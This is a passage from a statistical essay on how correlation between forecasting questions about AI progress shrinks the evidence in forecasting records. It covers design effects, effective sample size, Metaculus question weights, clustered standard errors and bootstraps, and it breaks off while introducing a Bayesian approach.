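Forecasters can exploit correlated questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) discusses questions about 2025 that depended on who would win the 2024 US presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, but a forecaster has a better chance of topping the ranking by picking one winner and answering as if that were certain. The same trick works with the pace of AI. Suppose ten questions will all resolve yes if AI moves fast and no if it doesn't, with each outcome equally likely. Someone who says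 50% to all of them gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), and someone who says 90% gets 0.01 if AI moves fast and 0.81 if it doesn't. Saying 90% gives a much worse expected score, 0.41, but it beats the honest forecast half the time, and if a third forecaster says 10%, the honest one never comes first.

### Where the dependence comes from

Releases and new methods are the most visible source of this correlation, and their effects can last for years. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, to be 23% at the end of 2026, but it was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected models to reach a *time horizon* of three hours by the end of 2026, meaning that they could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person that long. Models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to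 have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. These misses may mostly come from one mistake about whether the faster trend would continue, so they may be weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI than they appear. GDP and employment depended less on that trend, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on them by now.

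Questions about different thresholds for the same quantity are logically dependent. If a platform asks whether the best FrontierMath score will pass 30%, 40% and 50% by a certain date, one score settles all three questions, and passing 50% means passing the other two. The outcomes are still not perfectly correlated. For example, with a 60% chance of passing the lower of two thresholds and a 30% chance of passing the higher, the correlation between the outcomes is 0.53. The average Brier score across many closely spaced thresholds is roughly the CRPS of a single numeric question, so twenty thresholds provide little more information than one well-specified probability distribution.

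Platforms also ask the same question for several dates. Metaculus has a question group about the best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) does the same for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score so far can't go down, so a high score on an early date sets a floor for the later ones. Barnett (2021) also wrote a Metaculus question about the MATH score by 2025. MATH was in the persuasion tournament too, and in forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the superforecasters in Steinhardt's project underestimated progress by the widest margins, and that the Metaculus crowd did better. Anyone who cites Steinhardt's project and the tournament as two independent cases of superforecasters underestimating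 AI is partly counting MATH twice.

A shared data source can link questions even if the events are unrelated. Four of the AI Digest survey's questions depended on one scorecard that OpenAI published about its own models. When OpenAI revised the scorecard in April 2025, AI Digest expected to lose two of the four questions but lost only one. Paleka and colleagues point out that ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI systems' forecasting ability, took 3,220 of its 6,402 questions from a single database of armed conflicts.

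How much a shock affects a forecasting record also depends on when people last updated their forecasts. A Metaculus question on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, stayed open until December 31, 2024. The community forecast was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%, which suggests that much of the crowd already knew the answer. In contrast, Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants stopped updating on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so they could not take its release into account.

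### Four AI results from the persuasion tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate on the tournament's resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, with weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

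The two groups differed much more on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks, including QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts, and on the question about gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
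| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four outcomes surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. The last column is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly each outcome favors the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the result would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two groups were equally likely to be right about AI would then be 98% sure that the experts were right.

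Suppose instead that the outcomes were fully dependent, with the pace of AI deciding all four. A pace fast enough for the least likely event would be fast enough for the other three, so the probability of all four is the smallest of the four probabilities. Both groups gave the Olympiad the lowest probability, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The ratio is only about 3.7 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence in the experts from 50% to 79%. The other three results add no evidence once the Olympiad result is known. The one-factor model covers the cases between independence and full dependence.

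| Latent correlation r | Experts' probability of all four | Superforecasters' probability of all four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.003% | 65 |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.43% | 7 |
| 1 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Most of the drop in evidence comes as the correlation first rises above zero, and a modest correlation of 0.3 removes more than four-fifths of the apparent evidence. A higher correlation is plausible because all four results came from progress in language models, and MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics. Full dependence is not plausible because benchmarks have their own quirks. For example, the community forecast on a Metaculus question about the hard subset of QuALITY was 80.6, which was too high, as the result was 69.7.

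These ratios assume, among other things, that each figure is the probability of a yes/no event, such as a score at least as high as the real one. A likelihood ratio for the exact score would use the height of each group's curve at that score, and could be larger or smaller.

The four probabilities are also group figures, and possibly no single person held all four. Multiplying group figures ignores that some people are bullish about everything. Suppose half of a group gives 45% to each of four independent events, and the other half gives 5%. The group's average for each event is 25%, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.4%. But the average of the members' own probabilities for all four events happening is 2%, about five times as high.

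Finally, the table assumes that both groups had the same view of how closely the outcomes were linked. The tournament's forecasts for separate questions don't show whether they did. If the experts thought the four outcomes were independent and the superforecasters thought r was 0.5, their joint probabilities would be 0.20% and 0.43%, and the evidence would favor the superforecasters by about 2 to 1. That combination of views is unlikely, but it shows that separate probabilities don't determine a joint one.

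The choice of questions also matters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology too, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. If one shared variable drives AI and another drives clean technology, these six questions are closer to two tests of the experts' optimism than to six, and the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on clean technology.

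## Effective sample size and question weights

A whole record can amount to fewer independent tests than it has questions, just as six questions can amount to about two. The *effective sample size* of a record is the number of independent questions that would give an average score of the same precision. It depends on the number of questions and how strongly their scores are correlated.

### The variance of a correlated average

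Take n scores that each have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent questions would give σ²/n. The other factor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample several people from each neighborhood. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives

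effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even a weak correlation ρ greatly reduces the effective sample size, because the formula multiplies it by n − 1. Suppose 64 questions all depend on one factor, such as the pace of AI progress. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 4.15 and the 64 questions are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 7.3 and they are equivalent to about 9.

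| Questions sharing one factor | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 18.6 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

The effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 no number of questions is worth more than 10. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies human comparisons of AI models, turns the formula around to get the number of observations needed for an effective size of n₀:

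n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

At ρ = 0.1, an effective size of 8 takes 36 questions, 9 takes 81 and 9.5 takes 171. No number of questions gives an effective size of 10, because the denominator is zero at n₀ = 10. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports this ceiling in real data from language models that rated the same items repeatedly. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from 10 to 20 ratings per item raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123, and the limit was 1.130.

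Correlation between questions matters to the 2023 dispute over whether the Metaculus crowd was "near chance". If the 64 questions were independent, a crowd no better in the long run than always saying 50% would have had about an 8% chance of getting a Brier score of 0.207 or better. That chance rises to roughly 24% if ρ is 0.05 and 30% if ρ is 0.1. A forecaster who rightly gives 80% on every question would expect to beat the 0.25 baseline by three standard errors if the questions were independent, but by only 1.1 if ρ is 0.1.

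Values of 0.05 and 0.1 for ρ are plausible for a record about AI, although nobody has measured ρ well. Suppose that faster AI progress makes each of 64 events more likely, with the illustrative latent correlation of 0.3 used earlier, and that a forecaster correctly gives 20% to some of the events and 80% to the rest. Forecasts on opposite sides of 50% offset each other, so ρ depends on how many events are in each group. The formula still works if ρ is the average over all pairs of questions.

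| Forecasts of 20% | Forecasts of 80% | Average ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0.16 | 5.7 |
| 56 | 8 | 0.10 | 8.9 |
| 48 | 16 | 0.05 | 15 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.01 | 34 |

A forecaster who leans the same way on three-quarters of the questions is already at 0.05.

### Questions in clusters

Most records have some structure. A *cluster* is a group of questions whose scores are expected to move together, such as several questions about one benchmark, and ρ within a cluster is called the *intraclass correlation*. If every cluster has m questions and different clusters are independent, each score is correlated with only m − 1 others, so the design effect is

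1 + (m − 1)ρ

If questions in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 64 questions in eight independent clusters of eight have a design effect of 1.7 and an effective sample size of about 38. With b clusters, the effective sample size cannot exceed b/ρ, no matter how many questions each cluster contains, but adding clusters raises this limit.

Strong clustering can greatly reduce a test's effective sample size. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The intraclass correlation averages 0.896 across 30 models, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. Accounting for the clustering widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark cannot separate the three leading models, which scored within a point of each other.

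Clusters of forecasting questions usually differ in size. Anglin suggests using the average cluster size in the formula as a reasonable approximation, but this fails when a few clusters are much larger than the rest. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) instead uses the *size-biased mean*, the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. This is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen question belongs to.

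Suppose that 36 of 64 questions depend on the pace of AI and the other 28 are unrelated to it and to each other. The questions then form 29 clusters with an average size of 2.2 and a size-biased mean of 20.7. With ρ = 0.1 in the large cluster, the correct effective sample size is 22, which is what the size-biased mean gives. Using the plain average gives 57.

### Estimating ρ

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that lies between clusters:

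ρ = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

One way to estimate ρ, the correlation between scores in the same cluster, is to measure how much the clusters' average scores vary. If the scores were independent, the averages of clusters of m questions would have variance σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single score. Dividing the observed variance of the averages by σ²/m gives an estimate of the design effect. Subtracting 1 from that and dividing by m − 1 gives an estimate of ρ.

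Estimating ρ takes many clusters, because the estimate comes from the variation among their averages. Suppose the true ρ is 0.1 in the earlier example of eight clusters of eight questions. If the cluster averages are roughly normal, the estimate will fall between −0.08 and 0.41 in 95% of such records. The effective size calculated from it will range from about 16 to more than 150, and the upper figure is absurd for a record of 64 questions.

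Anglin's correction for having few clusters multiplies the effective size by (z/t)², where z is 1.96 and t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. The factor is 0.69 for eight clusters and 0.50 for five. Anglin tested the correction on simulated classifiers that labeled about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, with a ρ of about 0.1. With 20 people, a standard type of 95% interval contained the true accuracy 93.0% of the time without the correction and 94.7% with it. The correction allows for uncertainty about the spread between clusters, but not for errors in assigning questions to clusters.

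Estimators can also disagree when there are many clusters. Noonan treated 946 documents as clusters of sentences and examined how precisely a sample could locate the 90th percentile of the sentences' scores. The method based on cluster totals gave a ρ of 0.037, and a standard analysis of variance gave 0.063. For samples of about 1,000 sentences, these imply effective sizes of 497 and 372. Repeated sampling of whole documents gave 485, so the method based on totals was closer in this case. The two methods weight clusters differently, which matters when some clusters are more correlated internally than others.

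Differences in difficulty between clusters of questions can look like correlation within them. If one cluster consists of calibrated 60% forecasts and another of calibrated 90% forecasts, their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the cluster averages will tend to differ even if every outcome is independent. For calibrated forecasts, an analyst can avoid this by subtracting the expected score p(1 − p) from each score before estimating ρ. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, had a similar problem when comparing two sets of prompts. The design effect was 3.83 when estimated separately within each set but 5.35 when the sets were pooled, because pooling counted the difference between the sets as variation between clusters.

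If one shock affects every score in a record, ρ can't be estimated from that record. A fast year for AI shifts all the scores together, so the average moves, but the spread around it may look the same as it would for independent scores. The whole record is one cluster, so there is no variation between clusters to measure. An analyst has to bring in data from other periods, or assume several values of ρ and show the result for each. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends that AI safety tests report either an estimate of ρ or an upper bound on it, along with the effective sample size.

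### One record, several effective sizes

A record's effective sample size depends on which statistic the analyst is estimating, because ρ differs between statistics. In Noonan's documents, about 1,000 sentences were equivalent to 217 independent ones for estimating the median score and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

The same thing happens with forecasts. The forecaster above correctly gave 20% to 32 events and 80% to the other 32. In a fast year for AI, the two halves largely offset each other in the average Brier score, but a larger share of the events still happens.

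| What the analyst calculates from the 64 questions | Average ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's average Brier score | 0.01 | 34 |
| The share of events that happened | 0.15 | 6 |
| Lead over a rival who is 5 points higher on every question | 0.15 | 6 |
| Lead over a rival who is 5 points closer to 50% on every question | 0.01 | 34 |

The forecaster's expected lead over either rival is 0.0025. Against the rival whose forecasts are higher on every question, the standard error of that lead is about 0.016, more than six times the lead.

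A comparison between forecasters needs the ρ of the paired differences. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines ρ this way for an experiment with AI code editing, as the share of the variance in paired differences that lies between tasks. Using the ρ of the raw scores can make a comparison look either more or less precise than it is. *Who Gets Named* points out that when several models answer the same prompts, the shared prompts make comparisons between models more precise, so the usual design effect would correct in the wrong direction. In the table, the raw scores' ρ of 0.01 happens to be right for one rival and is far too low for the other.

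An effective sample size also describes only the variance, and it can mislead about rare events. Suppose a forecaster rightly gives 99% to each of 64 events. If the events are independent, there is a 53% chance that all of them happen. With a latent correlation of 0.3, the scores have a ρ of about 0.05 and an effective sample size of about 16. Sixteen independent events would all happen 85% of the time, but the actual chance that all 64 events happen is about 71%. Kaur calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

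### Metaculus's question weights

In 2024, Metaculus proposed a simpler method for its tournament between AI bots and professional forecasters. It gives correlated questions less weight in the average, which avoids having to estimate ρ. Its example is a set of 15 questions about which countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. Many of the answers will be Yes if the disease spreads, and most will be No if it is contained, so the set provides more information than one question but less than 15 independent ones.

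A question gets a weight of 1 the first time it is asked, 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time and so on. When N questions are logically related, such as "Will X be greater than 0?" and "Will X be greater than 1?", each gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Some questions are similar without being repeats or logically related, such as questions about a politician's approval on two dates. Metaculus staff set the weights for these questions by judgment. About 40% of the questions in the 2024 analysis had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

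The weights have a statistical justification. If clusters are independent and have the same expected score, the average is most precise when each question's weight is 1 divided by its cluster's design effect. The total weight is then the effective sample size, and Metaculus uses it as the number of questions in its significance tests. Setting N divided by the total weight equal to 1 + (N − 1)ρ and solving for ρ gives the correlation that the formula implies.

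| Related questions | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.9 | 0.16 |

There is no general reason for questions in large groups to be less correlated than questions in small ones. Metaculus defends the formula as reasonable for small N and much better than treating the questions as independent, and its largest group had six questions. The weights for repeated questions are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A question asked twice has a total weight of 1.5, which implies a ρ of 0.33, while two logically related questions have a total of 1.06. Metaculus had a separate reason to give repeats less weight, since bots could copy the forecasts other people published the first time.

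The formula also ignores which side of 50% each forecast is on. In the previous section's example of two benchmark thresholds, the outcomes had a correlation of 0.53. The correct forecasts, 60% and 30%, are on opposite sides of 50%, so their scores have a correlation of −0.53, and the formula's 0.89 is far off. Metaculus's own example of a large group is 64 questions about whether each team will win a basketball championship. Exactly one team wins, so the outcomes are slightly negatively correlated. The group should get a low weight because it is really one question with 64 possible answers, but a value for ρ does not capture that.

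Rough weights can raise the effective sample size almost as much as exact ones. In the record with 36 questions about the pace of AI and 28 unrelated ones, the unweighted average has an effective size of 22 if ρ is 0.1. The best weights give each of the 36 questions 0.22 and raise the effective size to 36. Metaculus's formula gives them 0.14, which is too low, but the effective size is still 35.

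In a small set of forecasts about AI, how the questions are grouped matters more than the formula used to weight them. Of the AI Digest survey's ten resolved questions, five were about benchmarks, three about OpenAI's risk ratings, one about revenue and one about something else. If the benchmark questions form one group and the ratings questions another, the formula gives a total weight of about 5.7. The total falls to 4.0 if the benchmark, ratings and revenue questions form a single group because they all depend on the pace of AI. Both groupings are defensible, so an analyst who has already seen the scores could choose whichever gives the result they prefer. Metaculus planned to avoid this in its next tournament by assigning weights when questions launch.

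### What the weights changed

Metaculus recalculated its September 22, 2024 bot leaderboard using question weights. One of its own bots, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, rose from 13th to 6th. It had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which counted as 1.5 questions after weighting. A bot written by a Metaculus employee fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had forecast on more than 100 questions. Another Metaculus bot's average score improved from −5 to −2.

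These changes show that the ranking depended heavily on a choice that reasonable people could make differently. Nobody knows the bots' true skill, so the changes don't establish that the weighted ranking was better.

Metaculus also expected the weighted and unweighted leaderboards to converge given enough questions. This is right if there are many independent groups, none of them very large, and forecasters are equally good on grouped and ungrouped questions. Both averages then approach the same long-run value.

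If a forecaster is better on one kind of question, the average that weights each row equally and the average that weights each question equally converge to different values. Noonan gives an example from data on AI reasoning, where questions with more rows tended to have lower scores. Weighting questions equally instead of rows changed the share of the data below a cutoff from 89.1% to 84.1%, and more data of the same kind would not close that gap.

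The weighted and unweighted averages also fail to converge when a shared shock affects some groups more than others. Suppose half of a tournament's questions are about AI benchmarks, in groups of three, and the other half are unrelated to each other. Each benchmark question has a weight of 0.5 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the benchmark questions make up half of the unweighted average and a third of the weighted one. If a surprising release worsens the average Brier score on the benchmark questions by 0.10, it worsens the unweighted average by 0.050 and the weighted one by 0.033. Adding more questions in the same proportions does not reduce this difference of 0.017.

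If the shock affects all groups equally, the weighted and unweighted averages converge on a number that still includes the shock. For example, if 300 questions form 100 groups of three, with a ρ of 0.5 within groups, as the formula assumes, and 0.1 between questions in different groups, the weights add up to 150 but the effective sample size is only 9.5. Tripling the number of groups would not raise it to 10. Agreement between the weighted and unweighted leaderboards therefore does not show that the noise has gone. Metaculus acknowledges that its method does not capture the full covariance between questions. This omission matters more for a record made up entirely of questions about AI than for a tournament on elections, storms and gasoline prices.

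Metaculus still uses weights. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a participant's rank depends on the sum of their Peer scores, each multiplied by the question's weight, and a weight typically changes when a question is highly correlated with others in the tournament. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave lower weights to some of the questions that only bots answered, while all 99 questions that the professionals answered had a weight of 1. When it recalculated the ranking without weights, the top ten bots were the same, and only 8th and 10th place swapped. The ranking was much more stable than in 2024, perhaps because there were more questions or because fewer of them were related. This check can't reveal a shock common to all the questions, because the shock would affect the scores with or without weights.

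## Clustered standard errors and bootstraps

Question weights require someone to judge in advance how much information a group of related questions holds. A *clustered standard error* instead estimates the uncertainty from the scores themselves. The analyst only has to decide which questions belong in the same cluster. Scores within a cluster can be correlated in any way, so the analyst doesn't need to pick a value of ρ, but the clusters must be independent of each other and there must be enough of them.

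### The calculation, step by step

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, answered the same twelve questions about AI. The paired difference on each question is B's Brier score minus A's, so positive numbers favor A. All figures are in hundredths of a point.

| Cluster | Paired differences | Sum | Sum minus (cluster size × 2.17) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 6, 5, 7, 6 | 24 | 15.33 | 235.1 |
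| Company revenue | −1, 0, −2 | −3 | −9.50 | 90.3 |
| Risk ratings | 1, 0, 2 | 3 | −3.50 | 12.3 |
| Regulation | 3, −1 | 2 | −2.33 | 5.4 |

1. Average the twelve differences. They add up to 26, so A leads by 26/12 = 2.17.
2. In each cluster, add up the amounts by which the differences exceed or fall short of 2.17. This gives the fourth column.
3. Square the four totals and add them up, for 343.1.
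4. Multiply by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. Here that is 4/3.
5. Take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

As a formula, with T for a cluster's total from step 2 and n for the number of questions,

clustered standard error = √( G/(G − 1) × ΣT² ) / n

The clustered standard error is 1.78, while the ordinary standard error, which treats the twelve questions as independent, is 0.91. With the ordinary standard error, A's lead is 2.4 standard errors, which is significant because twelve independent questions require about 2.2. With the clustered standard error, the lead is only 1.2 standard errors, far short of the 3.18 needed for significance under a t distribution with G − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom.

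The two standard errors differ because the ordinary one squares each deviation separately, while the clustered one squares each cluster's total. Squaring the total adds the products of every pair of deviations in the cluster. The four benchmark deviations are all positive, so the square of their total is 235, while their squares add up to 61. Deviations with opposite signs offset each other in the cluster's total, which can make the clustered standard error smaller than the ordinary one.

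The benchmark cluster accounts for 69% of the 343.1. Without those four questions, A's lead would fall from 2.17 to 0.25. The data are consistent with A being better only at forecasting benchmarks, or with one surprising release having helped A on all four questions.

### Choosing the clusters

The formula allows any pattern of correlation within clusters but is correct only if there is none between them, as MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists. An analyst of AI forecasts can cluster questions in at least three ways.

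One way to cluster forecasting questions is by driver, meaning whatever is most likely to move their outcomes together, such as progress in reasoning models or investment in data centers. This comes closest to the source of the correlation, but it relies on judgment.

Grouping by data source is more objective. It would keep together, for example, the AI Digest questions that depended on OpenAI's scorecard. However, it misses correlation caused by events such as the announcement of o3, which affected benchmarks run by different organizations.

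Grouping by date accounts for shocks that affect many topics at once. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 24 methods of forecasting sales with the one their company already used. Their significance test pooled 66,068 errors, but a single month's change in demand affects thousands of them. They therefore averaged the differences between methods within each calendar month and reran the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the company's own still did. The gaps were large, and the authors warn that monthly averaging could change the result where gaps are small.

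A shock matters if it happens after a question's last forecast and before its outcome, so two AI questions can share a shock if those periods overlap, even when they resolve on different dates. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) had this problem with repeated forecasts on the same prediction markets, so its tests treat each market as one observation. The intraclass correlation was 0.008 for one model and 0.141 for another, so a value of ρ that is right for one forecaster may be wrong for another. The paper's 65 clusters gave 80% power to detect a lead of 0.35 standard deviations. One model's effect was 0.19 standard deviations, which would take about 215 clusters to detect.

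Clusters can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose the risk ratings and regulation questions in the example depend on the same events and should form one cluster. Merging them leaves three clusters and raises the standard error only from 1.78 to 1.93. But with 2 degrees of freedom, the lead has to be 4.30 standard errors to be significant, up from 3.18, and the 95% confidence interval for A's lead extends 8.3 either side of the average, up from 5.7. If the merger was unnecessary, the interval is much wider than it needs to be.

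Now suppose we instead merge the benchmark and revenue questions because both depend on the pace of AI. Their totals, 15.33 and −9.50, largely cancel, so the standard error falls to 0.73, which is below the ordinary standard error. Combining questions into fewer clusters is therefore not always more cautious. With three clusters, a low standard error can easily be a coincidence.

MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two rules of thumb for choosing clusters. The first is to use the broadest feasible clusters, which they consider dangerous if it leaves only a few clusters or very unequal ones. The second is to use the grouping that gives the largest standard error, which is less likely to produce false positives but can make intervals wider than necessary. In the example, the second rule would prevent merging benchmarks with revenue.

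*Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) gives a formal test of whether narrow clusters are broad enough. It compares the variance of the estimate under narrow clusters with the variance under broad ones. If the narrow clusters are right, the two should differ only by chance. The test is hard to use on AI forecasts because it has little power when a record has only a few broad clusters, and failing to detect a correlation doesn't show that there is none. The 2022 guide also warns that choosing clusters according to such a test leads to too many false positives, since the test will sometimes miss correlation that exists.

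Clusters, like question weights, are safest when fixed before anyone has seen the scores. For existing records, an analyst can report the result for each defensible grouping.

### Two-way clustering

Questions may be related in more than one way. A benchmark question from 2024 shares a driver with a benchmark question from 2025, and a date with a 2024 question about company revenue. Two-way clustering allows for both. Calculate the variance of the average with questions grouped by driver, then by date, then by the combination of the two, and use

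variance = V(driver) + V(date) − V(driver and date)

Pairs of questions that share both a driver and a date appear in each of the first two terms, so the last term keeps them from counting twice. Making a separate cluster for each combination of driver and date would instead treat the two benchmark questions as independent, because their dates differ.

Two-way clustering needs enough groups in both directions, and a record covering three years has only three yearly groups. The subtraction in its variance formula can also produce a negative variance. MacKinnon and colleagues note that dropping the subtracted term avoids this and is valid under some assumptions. Two-way clustering still treats questions that share neither a driver nor a date as independent, so it does not account for a trend that affects every topic for several years.

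### Why few clusters cause trouble

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. One reason is that they use deviations from the sample average, which each cluster pulls toward itself. In the example, the benchmark questions raised the average to 2.17. If the two forecasters were really equally good, the benchmark cluster's deviation from the true average would be 24, not 15.33.

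The standard error is also a noisy estimate. With four clusters of equal size and roughly normal totals, it is typically off by about 40%. The t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom allows for this, but only if the clusters are similar in size and variability.

No number of clusters is always enough. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favorable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavorable ones. Their most extreme case has half of the sample in a single cluster. In simulations of this case, tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate that approached 50% as the number of clusters rose to 201. Similarly, half of the AI Digest survey's ten resolved questions were about benchmarks.

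Tiny clusters add little evidence. The guide says to treat 25 clusters of about 200 observations each, plus 15 with only a few, as 25 clusters. By the same logic, a record with five large groups of AI questions and 15 miscellaneous single questions provides somewhat more evidence than five clusters would, but much less than 20 would.

If all the questions form one cluster, its deviations from the average add up to zero. The formula then multiplies zero by 1/0, so the result is undefined. A shock that reaches every cluster causes the same problem less visibly, and none of the repairs below can fix it.

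### CR2 and Satterthwaite degrees of freedom

*CR2* is a version of the clustered standard error that corrects each cluster separately. Suppose the scores were independent with variance σ². A cluster with m of the n questions would have a squared total of mσ² on average if the deviations were from the true average. Because they are from the sample average, the expected value is only mσ²(1 − m/n). CR2 therefore divides each squared total by 1 − m/n:

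CR2 standard error = √( Σ T²/(1 − m/n) ) / n

CR2 multiplies each cluster's term by 1/(1 − m/n), where m is the number of questions in the cluster and n is the total. The benchmark cluster has a third of the questions, so its term rises from 235.1 to 352.7. The regulation cluster has a sixth, so its term rises from 5.4 to 6.5. The standard error rises from 1.78 to 1.86. If all clusters are the same size, the factor is G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and CR2 gives the same answer as the ordinary clustered formula.

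A related version, often called CV3, is the *jackknife*. It recalculates A's lead with each cluster left out in turn, which gives 0.25, 3.22, 2.56 and 2.40. The variance is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and 2.17, multiplied by (G − 1)/G, which gives a standard error of 1.94. MacKinnon and colleagues report that simulations usually favor this version, though it is sometimes too cautious.

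CR2 is normally used with *Satterthwaite degrees of freedom*, which are chosen so that the t distribution best matches how noisy the standard error is, given the sizes of the clusters. That noise is calculated from how much the estimated variance would fluctuate under a simple model of the scores. The resulting number of degrees of freedom is usually not a whole number and can be far less than G − 1.

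The example has 2.8 degrees of freedom rather than 3 if the simple model is one of independent scores. The AI Digest questions could be grouped into a cluster of five on benchmarks, a cluster of three on risk ratings, and two single-question clusters. This grouping gives 1.9 degrees of freedom, so a lead would need to be about 4.4 standard errors to be significant. A test that ignored the clusters and used 1.96 would require less than half as many standard errors, and its standard error would probably also be too small.

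### The wild cluster bootstrap

A *wild cluster bootstrap* replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. It starts by supposing that the two forecasters are equally good. For each cluster, it then flips a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of all the paired differences. This keeps the sizes of the clusters and the correlation within them, but makes it random which forecaster does better in each cluster. It then recalculates the lead divided by its clustered standard error. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of results at least as far from zero as the value from the original data.

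MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using some version of this method almost all the time in regression analysis. Every artificial sample has the same cluster sizes as the real one, which helps because differences in size between clusters are often the main source of trouble. The method works less well as clusters become fewer and less alike.

### Bayesian clustered models

A Bayesian model starts with a distribution over the unknown quantities, such as a forecaster's true accuracy and how much it varies between clusters. It then gives more weight to the values that make the observed data more likely. The resulting interval averages over many possible strengths of correlation instead of relying on one noisy estimate.

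Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approach on simulated language model evaluations. "CLT" stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies using a normal distribution for averages of large samples. In their model of clustered questions, an AI has an overall probability of answering correctly, and each cluster has its own probability that varies around the overall one. They drew 100 values of the overall probability and, for each value, created 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They checked *coverage*, which is how often an interval contains the true value.

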